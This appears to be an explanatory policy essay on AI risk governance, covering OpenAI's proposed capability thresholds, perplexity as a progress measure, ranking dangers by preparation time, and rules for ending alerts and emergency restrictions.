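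Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want AI companies to share their thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

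They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Companies could compare perplexity easily if they used the same text and allowed for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. But perplexity is only distantly related to any particular danger, since two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in hacking ability after further training. It could be used to select models for closer testing, much as computing power is now. Altman and Brockman themselves want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

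Governments should decide whether to impose emergency restrictions on a whole industry, because those restrictions burden companies and customers who had no part in the incident. A company's own staff should be free to stop their own systems without waiting for a government decision.

### Ranking dangers that have no date

A critic could object that undated triggers give no way to set priorities. If five capabilities are all dangerous and nobody will say when any of them will cause harm, a government with money for only two programmes can't decide which capabilities to address.

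One step is to rank dangers by how much time is left to prepare for them. Suppose a model could reach a critical level in hacking in six months at the earliest, and safeguards take three months to prepare. That leaves three months to spare. If a critical level in biology is at least 12 months away but its safeguards take 18 months, preparation is already six months behind. Biology should therefore come first, even though its critical level is forecast to arrive later. This ranking uses capability forecasts and response times, not forecasts of harm.

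When two dangerous capabilities already exist, the government has to compare their expected losses, but rough ranges may be enough. If attacks on hospitals have a 20 to 80 percent chance a year of doing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $200 million to $800 million a year. If an epidemic has a 0.1 to 1.5 percent chance a year of doing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion to $15 billion a year. If a safeguard would remove a tenth of either risk for the same price, the government should buy the one against epidemics, even though the estimate of that risk varies by a factor of 15.

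The critic is right when the ranges overlap. A quarter of the respondents in the survey by Parry and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, which would bring the expected loss down to $50 million. Anyone who takes that figure seriously needs a better forecast of harm to rank the two dangers.

### Ending an alert

People stop paying attention to alerts that never end, and AI capabilities don't subside the way volcanic unrest does. An alert therefore needs a review date and conditions for lowering it, both published when it begins. Reviewers should also decide on the alert and the safeguards separately.

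| What has changed | The alert | The safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests show that the model is well below the threshold | End it | Remove them if they are costly |
| Defenders have closed the route to harm | Lower it once outsiders confirm this | Keep them until then |
| The safeguards have become routine for every new model | Replace it with a standing notice | Keep them |
| A rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards | Raise it for defenders | Review what they still prevent |
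| A year has passed without harm | No change for that reason alone | Keep them |

Several company frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a model with the same capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Relaxing safeguards can be reasonable under those conditions, but the competitor's release has still increased the danger to the public. Hospitals and software makers therefore need a stronger warning just when the developer has less reason to restrict its own model.

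The Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk but none adds enough to exceed the limit. If the limit is 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk per model, ten models that each add 0.1 points all pass, and together they add 1 point. Reviewers should therefore also compare total risk with its level at a fixed past date.

Emergency restrictions should end by default, for instance after 30 days, unless someone can show that the monthly chance of harm is still high enough to justify keeping them. A month without harm isn't enough to show that the attackers have gone, because effective restrictions would prevent harm even if they were still trying. Reviewers therefore have to count attempts. If an active campaign makes an average of three attempts a week, the chance of seeing none in two weeks is about 0.25 percent. After two weeks without an attempt, officials who had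 been 80 percent sure that the campaign was continuing should be only about 1 percent sure, provided that they would still notice the attackers if they changed methods.

The threshold for lowering an alert should be below the threshold for raising it, so that the alert doesn't keep switching on and off. A government might raise an alert at 50 attacks a week and lower it only after four weeks with fewer than 25.

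Restrictions can also end in stages. After its August pause, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work first. Each paused task could restart once it met the new security requirements, and the company prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the secure systems. OpenAI could decide which work to restart without predicting when the next break-in would occur.
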